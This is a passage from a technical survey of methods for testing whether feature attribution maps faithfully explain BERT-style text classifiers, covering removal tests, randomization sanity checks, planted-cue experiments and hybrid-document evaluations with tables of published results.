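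The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. The experimenter repeats the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. In the four-word example, the two maps become identical at every target, which is fair because they differ only by a power. But it also gives up part of what Zhao and Aletras wanted, which was to let the sizes of the scores count as well as their order.

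The correction works much better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. With it, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models when averaged over five datasets, but on comprehensiveness they still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. On SST2's short film-review sentences, they had the highest comprehensiveness on one model and the second highest on the other. A measure that ranks random scores this high is not a safe way to choose between methods, even if Grad-ELLM's first place on average is real. The altered embeddings may also still differ from natural text, as the paper acknowledges.

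### Which removals should count?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, co-written by Madsen, takes a stricter approach. It rules out unfamiliar inputs by definition, counting only changes that the model's training included or explicitly prepared it for.

On this definition, deleting words from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT can't establish that a map is faithful, however large the fall. Replacing words with masks is not much better, since the fine-tuning data contained no masks. A model fine-tuned with masks meets the condition for masks but not for deleted words or half-blanked embeddings. The retrained models in ROAR were also trained on masked text, but they are not the model the experimenter wanted to explain.

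The definition's other condition is that the scores predict how much the output will change. This is also stricter than an ordinary removal test, because comprehensiveness needs only a good choice of top words. Guide Labs has a commercial reason to favour the definition, because its model, Steerling-8B, learned from masked text throughout pre-training. Still, requiring familiar inputs is reasonable, because a model's output on text unlike anything in its training is poor evidence of how it handles ordinary reviews.

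### Is a removal test circular?

Even with familiar masks, a removal test may be circular. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the test is itself an attribution method. If an experimenter deletes just one token and records the change, the AOPC is the same as that token's occlusion score. Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test measures how closely a map matches the result of another attribution method, which nobody has shown to be correct.

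They tested this on a BERT sentiment classifier for SST-2 with occlusion and two other methods. Marg replaces a word with other words that BERT considers likely in that position and averages the results. HEDGE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding. In the first four tests, the researchers changed the top 20% of words, either deleting them or replacing them with BERT's suggestions:

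| Test | Better | Occlusion | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | higher | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Area under curve, deletion | lower | **0.526** | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| AOPC, replacement | higher | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Area under curve, replacement | lower | 0.666 | 0.702 | **0.617** |
| AOPC, padding the unimportant words | higher | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |
| Area under curve, padding the unimportant words | higher | 0.896 | **0.984** | 0.874 |

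Occlusion scored best when the test deleted words, and Marg scored best when the test replaced them. HEDGE came last in all four tests, so Ju and colleagues designed two more to suit it, and it scored best in both. They could make any of the three methods score best by choosing the test.

The first four rows are more convincing than the last two. Deletion and replacement differ only in how they change the words, yet switching between them swapped the top two methods. The last two rows also change the direction of the test by padding the low-ranked words instead of the high-ranked ones. Methods can do well in one direction and badly in the other for legitimate reasons, so HEDGE's win doesn't depend only on the resemblance between method and test. The first four tests did agree that HEDGE's top words mattered least.

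Ju and colleagues argue that the obvious alternatives to removal tests also have problems. One is to compare maps with human explanations, which assumes that the model reasons as people do. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. BERT kept the same answer 64.0% of the time, and its confidence usually fell by less than 0.1. A person could hardly do that, so a faithful map might give the question little weight. But blanking out the questions is also a removal test, and BERT had always been given a question in training. An unchanged answer shows that BERT can reach that answer without the question, but it may still have used the question when it was there.

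The other alternative is to check that similar texts get similar maps. One attack that Ju and colleagues describe changed fewer than 10% of the words on average and kept the predicted label, but lowered the rank correlation between the maps by more than 20%. The maps could still be faithful, because the model may have reached the same label by processing the two texts differently, and a faithful map should reflect that difference. Comparing maps across translations has the same weakness.

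The best reply to the charge of circularity is to accept removal as the definition of importance. In their work on masked fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues define important tokens as those whose masking hurts the model's performance more than masking random tokens does. Under that definition, occlusion's win is neither surprising nor a problem, and it makes sense to search directly for the removal order that scores best, as Zhou and Shah proposed.

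The test is still informative on this view, because a map can fail it. Occlusion masks one word at a time, while the test masks many together, and a method that works for single words can fail for combinations. Gradient methods such as IG don't mask any words, yet their maps usually score better than random ones on models that can handle masks. That would be unlikely if maps scored well only because the method that produced them resembled the test.

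But if we accept the definition, a high score means only that a map predicts how one model responds to one kind of removal, so the claim has to specify the removal procedure. Ju and colleagues' results for deletion and replacement don't contradict each other, because the two procedures measure different things. For an ordinary BERT with deleted words, the model's reaction to the damaged sentence also counts as importance under this definition. The definition can also miss redundant words that the model used but didn't need.

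## Would the map change if the model had learned something else?

When an experimenter replaces what BERT has learned, maps whose scores keep their signs usually change a great deal, while maps made from the size of the gradient alone change much less. The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from two 2021 studies that reached opposite conclusions.

Removal tests can't show whether the map depends on what the model learned, since even the printed list of emotive adjectives would probably score well on one. The list fails a randomization test because it still highlights "moving" after the network changes.

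### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two versions of the test for image classifiers. In the first, the experimenter makes a map from a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes a second map of the same input. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps match, the first can't show what the trained network learned.

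The experimenter usually resets the network in stages, first resetting the output layer and making a map, then also resetting the layer below it and making another, and so on to the bottom. Adebayo and colleagues also reset single layers while leaving the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

In the second version, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a text's label has nothing to do with its content, and trains a new network of the same design. Large networks can memorise such labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled examples, though accuracy on new examples was no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for both networks, it can't be explaining the connection between inputs and labels.

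Shuffling the labels changes BERT less than resetting its weights does, because the model trained on shuffled labels still starts from pre-trained weights. Some similarity between the two models' maps could therefore come from what BERT learned about language in pre-training, which a map can legitimately reflect.

On images, plain gradients passed and guided backpropagation failed, since its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The results for IG and input times gradient depended on how the maps were compared. A viewer could still make out a bird after several stages of resetting, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

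### Choosing a measure of similarity

Studies of text mostly use rank correlation, cosine similarity or the overlap between the top tokens. For two maps with scores $a_i$ and $b_i$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose four words score 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 before a reset, and 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 after it. The order has reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. The cosine is 0.98, because all the scores are positive and close together.

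This happens with real maps too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reset every weight of an image classifier and compared its maps for 28 images before and after the reset. Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top tenth.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's built-in maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE (covers random parts of the image) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
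| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE's maps appear not to depend on the weights at all when compared by cosine, but the other two measures show no similarity between its maps before and after the weights change. IG has the lowest cosine, though its overlap is still twice what chance would give.

### Integrated gradients on a randomized BERT

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on SST2 and reset it from the top down, with ten random resets at each stage. They made IG maps with and without the input multiplier, the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ in the IG formula, which is the difference between the real input and the baseline.

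For both kinds of map, the median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero from the first stage onwards. The multiplier mattered much more on images, where maps with it kept about twice as much structural similarity as maps without it. Structural similarity compares two pictures patch by patch.

The multiplier doesn't depend on the weights, so it can carry the input's structure into the map. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel has a multiplier of zero and scores zero whatever the network has learned. A dark background therefore stays dark in the map after every reset. In BERT, each token has 768 multipliers, and the program adds up the 768 products to get the token's score.

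Here is an invented token with three dimensions instead of 768. Its multipliers are 2, −1 and 1.

| | Average gradient | Products | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.6, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| After a reset | −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.4, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.51 |

The multipliers are the same in both rows, but the sum changes sign because the gradients have changed. The L2 norm changes much less. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the products, and they think the maps were more sensitive to the weights because positive and negative products cancelled out.

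The main results describe one sentence at a time, and the researchers found a similar pattern on only ten inputs. For shuffled labels, they show that the maps look different but report no numerical measure of similarity.

A median cosine near zero also doesn't prove that the resets changed how the map ranks words by absolute score. If each reset were equally likely to give the original map or the same map with all its signs reversed, half the cosines would be 1 and half −1. The median over many resets could then be anywhere between them, including zero, even though every map ranked the words by the same absolute scores. The real results are unlikely to be that extreme, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that rank correlations varied more for text than for images, so the spread matters as well as the median.

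### Two scores that a random network can pass

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed two common quality scores. Infidelity is the error made by using a map to predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map itself when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both. These are averages over ten inputs:

| Part of BERT reset | Infidelity, with multiplier | Max-sensitivity, with multiplier | Max-sensitivity, without |
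|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.330 | 0.0345 |
| Output layer | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.311 | 0.0337 |
| Output layers and top 6 of 12 layers | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.305 | 0.0348 |
| Output layers and top 11 of 12 layers | 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.281 | 0.0331 |

The infidelity figures are all effectively zero, and max-sensitivity hardly changes. BERT with nearly all of its layers randomized gets slightly better scores than the trained model. Neither score can therefore show that a map depends on what BERT learned.

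Both scores compare a map only with the network that produced it, or with another map from the same network. A random network is still a function, so a method can describe it accurately. A map can do well on max-sensitivity without describing the network at all. The printed list of adjectives would get a perfect score of zero, because small changes to the embeddings don't affect the list.

### Trained twice, or not trained at all

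*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, by a team at Amazon, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The team used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets: financial headlines, SST2, IMDB and short biographies classified by profession. Each classifier had a pre-trained encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a new two-layer "head", which turns those numbers into a label.

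The first test compares two models that have the same design and training data and differ only in the random starting weights of the head. The team expected their maps to be similar. The second test compares a trained model with a copy whose head has been reset to random weights, so the maps should differ.

The team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both top lists divided by the number in either. If each list holds the top 25% of tokens, unrelated rankings would score about 14%. SmoothGrad, shown in the table, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values.

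| Method | Two trained models, average of 16 cases | Trained and reset, average of 16 cases | Two trained models, BERT on SST2 | Trained and reset, BERT on SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% | 63% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| IG | 56% | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 63% | 23% |

Only KernelSHAP behaved as expected. With the plain gradient, a trained model's map was as similar to a random-head model's map as to another trained model's. For one headline about Nokia's share price, the trained and random-head models had the same top eight tokens, including a comma and a full stop.

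A Jaccard index of 63% means that the two trained models' lists share about 77% of their tokens, because every mismatch adds to the denominator. Agreement can be much lower on individual texts. For a sentence praising a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", two models that both predicted "positive" shared only "at" and "yarn" among their top six tokens.

The team also ran a removal test, replacing top-ranked tokens until the predicted label changed. On SST2 with the trained BERT, this took 22% of the tokens for KernelSHAP, 50% for the plain gradient and 61% for a random ranking. With the reset head it took 26%, 42% and 49%. The paper counts this as a failure because the maps beat random rankings even on the reset model.

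That reading is too harsh on the attribution methods, because the reset model's output still depends on some words more than others, and a faithful map should show which ones. The result is a better argument against treating a good removal score as evidence of what a model has learned. The result also didn't hold in every test. For BERT with a reset head, IG did worse than the random ranking on IMDB, and none of the gradient methods beat the random ranking on the headlines.

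### Why the two studies disagree

The models that the Amazon team calls untrained had their heads reset but kept their encoders, including any layers that fine-tuning had changed. On SST2, which has two classes of nearly equal size, the "untrained" BERT was only 21% accurate. Guessing would give about 50%, so this model was separating positive from negative sentences but attaching the wrong labels. With the labels swapped, it would have been 79% accurate. The smaller version of RoBERTa was 80% accurate without a swap.

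Keeping the encoder also keeps part of the gradient. Let $h(x)$ be the encoder's output and $g$ the head. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\, g(h(x)) = J_i^{T}v$$

where $J_i$ describes how the token's embedding affects $h$, and $v$ describes how $h$ affects the final score. Resetting the head changes $v$ but not $J_i$. If a token has a strong effect on $h$ in many directions, its gradient will probably be large for most choices of $v$.

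The Amazon team reduced each gradient to one number with the L2 norm, which discards signs. If a reset turned $v$ into $-v$, every summed score would change sign but the L2 norms would stay the same. BERT's 21% accuracy on SST2 suggests something like this reversal happened.

Whether the scores keep their signs probably matters more than how much of the network the researchers reset. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a median cosine near zero after resetting only BERT's output layer. KernelSHAP also keeps signs, and its overlap fell sharply when the Amazon team reset only the head. But this explanation is still a guess, because neither study ran the same randomization test on both signed and unsigned scores, and the two studies used different measures of similarity.

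The Amazon results have a sampling problem too. The similarity analysis covers only texts that both models labeled the same way. For the trained and reset BERT on SST2, the two accuracies imply that this was at most about a third of the sentences. The study also used only one reset model in each case. One of these, RoBERTa on IMDB, gave nearly every text the same label, and KernelSHAP's overlap in that case was 85%, far above its average.

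### Should equally accurate models have the same map?

The test with two trained models relies on implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. The two BERT models gave the same label for 88% to 98% of test texts, depending on the dataset, but such close agreement on labels doesn't mean they compute the same function.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, explain how much room this leaves for SHAP, LIME and other methods that remove words. Let $f$ and $f'$ be two models, $x_S$ a text with only the words in $S$ left, and $\delta$ the largest difference between the models' outputs on realistic texts. If $Q$ is the probability that an altered text is realistic, and no output is larger than $B$ in size, then

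$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\le \delta Q+2B(1-Q)$$

If every altered text is realistic, $Q$ is 1 and the two models must also agree on the altered texts, but if none is realistic, $Q$ is 0 and the formula doesn't guarantee any agreement on them. The Amazon team replaced missing words with the "unknown word" token, so two models could agree on every real review and still get different SHAP maps.

The models may also rely on different words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested a case where they couldn't. They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times on ten-word sentences in which only the name, "John" or "James", distinguished the two classes. They took 100 of these models, all with perfect accuracy, and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps were almost identical across models and gave high scores only to the name.

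They then replaced "James" with random words, so that no particular word identified the second class. For that class, each map's correlation with the average of the others fell to about 0.7. If the maps differ only by independent noise, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two of them, which is still far from zero. High scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, so agreement between models doesn't have to come from shared evidence.

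On real text, maps varied less among models that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than among models that sorted news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary. An earlier study, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), used the same approach on journalism, fine-tuning a French model related to BERT 200 times on the same 8,000 texts to compare the maps of equally accurate models.

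Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found closer agreement between maps than the Amazon team did. They fine-tuned BERT from two random initializations on each of four sentiment datasets, and the two models' maps correlated at 0.73 to 0.91. All their scores were unsigned, and they correlated the scores of all the tokens instead of comparing lists of the top-ranked ones. A method can evidently be stable without finding the words that matter. One of their methods, which traces attention weights back through the layers, produced maps that correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 between the two models, but deleting the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy little more than deleting random words.

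The maps from two trained models may therefore have low similarity because the models themselves differ. Atanasova and colleagues' rationale consistency measure tries to allow for such differences.

### Maps of whole sentences

The Amazon group suspected that scoring single tokens was part of the problem. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests with SHAP scores for whole sentences, on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They again used BERT, RoBERTa and the two smaller versions, giving twelve combinations of model and dataset.

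Sentence maps agreed more than token maps between two trained models in eight of the twelve cases, and differed more between trained and reset models in ten. The first result reversed on the Wikipedia articles, where token maps agreed more for all four models. With IG, sentence maps usually agreed more between trained models, but they distinguished trained from reset models less well than token maps did.

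Some of this improvement comes from having fewer items to rank. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences of the trained and reset models had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. If a review has eight sentences, the top quarter is two, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time. So the 49% is about what unrelated maps would give, whereas two random lists of fifty tokens would almost always overlap. The other main result is more impressive, because two trained models chose exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, against about 4% by chance in the eight-sentence example.

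Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. On film reviews with BERT, the overlap between runs was typically 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. An overlap can't exceed 100%, so for at least half the reviews, the token overlap between runs was 38% or less. This is lower than the 68% overlap in the earlier paper between two different BERT models on film reviews. The settings may have differed, or the earlier comparison may have used the same random samples for both models, which would make their maps look more alike.

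### Problems with resetting from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly in randomization tests on images but clearly beat several gradient methods in removal tests. They argue that the design of the randomization test partly explains this discrepancy.

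Resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers discard some part of the input, the reset layers can't respond to it, so a faithful map should give that part a low score both before and after the reset. In BERT, if the lower layers passed on very little information from the word "a", its score should stay low until the reset reached those layers.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more of the signal when a layer is reset. In one image network, resetting a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal had gone around that layer. Each BERT layer has skip connections around both its self-attention and its feed-forward network, so a faithful map of a partly reset BERT might keep some of its original pattern.

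Large activations can also remain prominent in the map when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues prove that if the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights give the group with smaller activations the greater positive contribution at most about 6% of the time. The proof assumes that activations are never negative, which isn't true of BERT, so the 6% figure doesn't directly apply to it.

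Their other objection is that noise gets an excellent score. A map of random numbers has no relation to the map before the reset, so it looks perfectly sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients in deep networks can be noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a reset affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also cite work in which the same method passed on one task and failed on another.

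Researchers still run the test on images with some of these corrections. *Playing the network backward* (2026) resets all the layers but leaves out structural similarity because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues. LIME and KernelSHAP produced completely flat maps when the random network's output no longer depended on the image. The paper counts those maps as having zero similarity to the originals, so both methods do well because of this scoring convention.

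### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied the same idea to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information such as sentiment from a model's internal activations. On film reviews, probes on every layer of pre-trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

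*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people may be able to name. In the largest Pythia text-generating model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from trained and random networks got similar scores for how well a language model could explain them. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, whereas the trained network's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

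*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that could also use attribution maps. The experimenter computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network and the same score $T_b$ for each of $B$ random networks. The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. With one, as in each of the Amazon team's comparisons, it is 0.5.

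Choosing a score for attribution maps is difficult. The paper suggests the correlation between a token's attribution and the actual effect of intervening on that token. But a perfectly faithful method would also score highly on random networks, so its score on the trained model could fail to reach significance. Comparing the maps directly avoids this problem but again requires choosing a similarity measure.

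### What passing proves

Sarpong and Commey call randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. The checks are necessary because a map that stays the same whatever the weights are can't describe what the model has learned. Given the objections from Binder and colleagues, this reasoning applies only to a map that doesn't change at all, not to one that still moderately resembles the original after a partial reset.

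A method can pass both the weight test and the label test even if its scores have nothing to do with how BERT classifies the review. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with BERT's weights and the text, then gives each token a random score. The same model and text always produce the same map, but changing one weight produces a completely different map, so the program passes both tests.

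Comparing two trained models would expose this program, because its maps for them would be unrelated. But the comparison would not detect a method that always favoured the beginning and end of a sentence and added a little noise from the weights. To test whether a map changes in the right way, an experimenter needs a model that is already known to use certain evidence, for instance because someone planted a cue in its training data.

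## Can a map find a cue that was planted in the model?

Some attribution methods find a planted cue in BERT almost every time, while other common methods often miss it. In the main study, the plain gradient with the L2 norm was the most reliable, ahead of LIME and well ahead of integrated gradients (IG). But the plain gradient with the L2 norm did much worse on a different type of network, and does badly on tests that depend on which class a word supports.

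### Planting the cue

To get a model that relies on known evidence, Bastings and colleagues add an artificial rule to the training data:

1. Choose a rule. For example, any text with the made-up token "#1" is positive, and any text with "#0" is negative.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the copies by the rule. Add them to the original data, which becomes 20% larger.
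3. Fine-tune one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue and get their labels from the rule.
5. Make maps of these texts for the first model, and check whether the cue ranks at the top.

Step 4 provides the evidence that the model uses the cue. BERT models trained with a cue averaged 99.9% accuracy on such texts, while models trained without it got 50%, no better than guessing. The rule sets the label regardless of the review's content, so nothing in the text except the cue could have produced the 99.9%. The models could still do their original task, since training with a cue lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the types of cue.

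Planting a cue gives only a partial ground truth. The cue should rank first in the map, but nobody knows the correct order of the other words.

### An example with one planted token

Suppose "#1" means positive and the review is "A dull #1 film with a fine cast". The model trained with the cue gives it a 0.99 probability of being positive, and the model trained without the cue gives it 0.20. These are invented scores from two attribution methods for the first model:

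| Token | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| dull | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| #1 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| with | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| fine | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| cast | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Map A finds the cue. Map B looks more sensible, because "fine" is a reason to call a review positive, but it ranks the cue third, behind two words that were also available to the model that gave the review 0.20.

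The main measure is precision. If the cue has $k$ tokens, it is the share of them that appear in the top $k$ places of the map, averaged over all the test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

Map A scores 1 and map B scores 0. If a cue has two tokens and a map ranks them first and ninth, the map scores 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the map's ranking a reader must go to find the whole cue. In this example it would be nine.

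### Which methods found the cues

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue. The first is a single token whose presence decides the label. The second is a token in context, where "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is also in the text. The third is an ordered pair, where "#0" and "#1" are both present and whichever comes first decides the label. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that neither token was enough by itself.

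Real shortcuts can have several tokens too. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT classifiers were trained on IMDB reviews. If a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest of the review. The "3" alone would not indicate a negative review.

They used three datasets. SST2's sentences average about 20 tokens, and IMDB's reviews are about ten times longer. The third contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, where one toxic phrase is enough for the label. These are the precision scores for BERT, using 3,000 altered copies for LIME and a baseline of mask tokens for IG:

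| Dataset and cue | Plain gradient, L2 norm | LIME | IG | Input times gradient | Plain gradient, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
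| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

LIME is almost perfect on single tokens but not on pairs, so a test with only single tokens would have made it look as good as the plain gradient. The gap is larger in the mean ranks. For the token in context on IMDB, a reader would have to go an average of 97 places down LIME's map to find both tokens, but only two places down the plain gradient's.

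Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM. Averaging their published scores over the nine tasks gives a very different ranking:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IG | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |

On the LSTM, the L2 norm scored close to 0.5 for every two-token cue, as it would if it usually found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Each score comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods mean little, but the differences between the two networks are large.

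### How much the settings matter

How scores are reduced to one per token has the largest effect in the BERT results. Switching from the L2 norm to the mean turns the best method into one of the worst. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another study, which used the mean, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

IG's results also depend on which output it explains. The table uses the raw class score, before BERT converts it to a probability. When IG explains the probability instead, its precision for a single token in the toxicity data falls from 0.70 to 0.28. The other gradient methods' results hardly change.

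LIME's score depends on which token it uses to replace words, as well as on the number of copies. On SST2 with a token in context, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because their fine-tuning used the "unknown word" token but never the mask token.

### Did the plain gradient win fairly?

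The L2 norm has an advantage in this test that may not reflect better maps. When "#0" comes first in an ordered pair, the label is negative. A method with signed scores might then give "#1" a large negative score, because that token would favour "positive" if it came first. This would put "#1" at the bottom of the ranking, even though the method had detected it. The L2 norm avoids this problem because it has no signs. The published results don't include IG or LIME ranked by absolute size, which would show how much this matters. But signs probably don't explain everything, since IG also missed many single tokens.

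The planted tokens are also new to BERT, so pre-training did not shape their embeddings. Input times gradient and IG both use the size of the embedding, which may put them at a disadvantage they wouldn't have with ordinary words.

A more general problem is that the planted tokens are easy to find because they are rare. The printed list of emotive adjectives would fail this test, but a program that ranked tokens by rarity would find every "#1" without using BERT. The plain gradient might also rank "#1" first only because it is rare. If it does so because the model relies on "#1", it should rank the token lower in the same texts for the model trained without the cue. Bastings and colleagues use that second model only to compare accuracy. Their LSTM results show that the plain gradient doesn't highlight rare tokens in every network, but it might still do so in BERT.

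### Texts assembled from known passages

Another design joins passages with different labels into one text and checks whether a map finds the evidence for a class in the passages with that label. This design doesn't plant a cue in the training data.

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from a test set and joined them ten at a time. A network classified each "hybrid document", and an attribution method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a sentence whose original label matched the prediction. They used Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts on twenty topics, and dropped any hybrid document whose predicted class matched none of its sentences' labels.

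The study predates BERT and covers five older networks. These are the shares of hits for two of them. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that runs the model on spans of up to six words.

| Method | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, newsgroups | CNN, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Input times gradient | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| IG | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
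| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The random score on Yelp is well above 0.5, probably because the network tends to predict whichever class supplied more of the sentences.

On the LSTM, the L2 norm is close to random. Poerner and colleagues think this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. With a single planted token, the most influential token is also the one that supports the predicted label, so a method can find it without making that distinction. A developer who only wants to know which words BERT is sensitive to may not need the distinction either.

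Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, brought the idea to DistilBERT. Their "mosaics" contain four short texts, or two for IMDB, with half from the target class. Positive scores should fall in the target-class texts and negative scores in the others. Write $P_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{in}}$ for the total sizes of the positive and negative scores inside the target-class texts, and $P_{\text{out}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ for those outside, after dividing each text's totals by its length. The measure is the share of attribution that has the right sign for its place:

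$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}+P_{\text{out}}+N_{\text{in}}}$$

The printed version leaves the minus signs on the negative scores. This must be a mistake, because a perfect map's correct positive and negative scores could then cancel out.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, "unknown word" baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
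| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods, including the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, scored about 0.5, which is chance level. The main version of the plain gradient used the mean, which also did badly on planted cues. An unsigned map would also be at a disadvantage because it has no negative scores to place correctly.

### What the assembled texts assume about the model

This design assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in passages with that label. A positive review can contain criticism, and Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that this can lower the score of a correct map. They use only texts that the model classifies correctly when given each one alone, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. When they used misclassified texts instead, the scores were lower and more variable.

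The test also assumes that the model treats joined passages much as it treats separate ones. It keeps sentences intact, so it avoids the broken grammar that deleting words can cause, but DistilBERT's fine-tuning data did not consist of joined reviews. Self-attention can also carry information between passages. If a harsh sentence changes how the model processes the praise next to it, a faithful map might assign some credit to the "wrong" passage.

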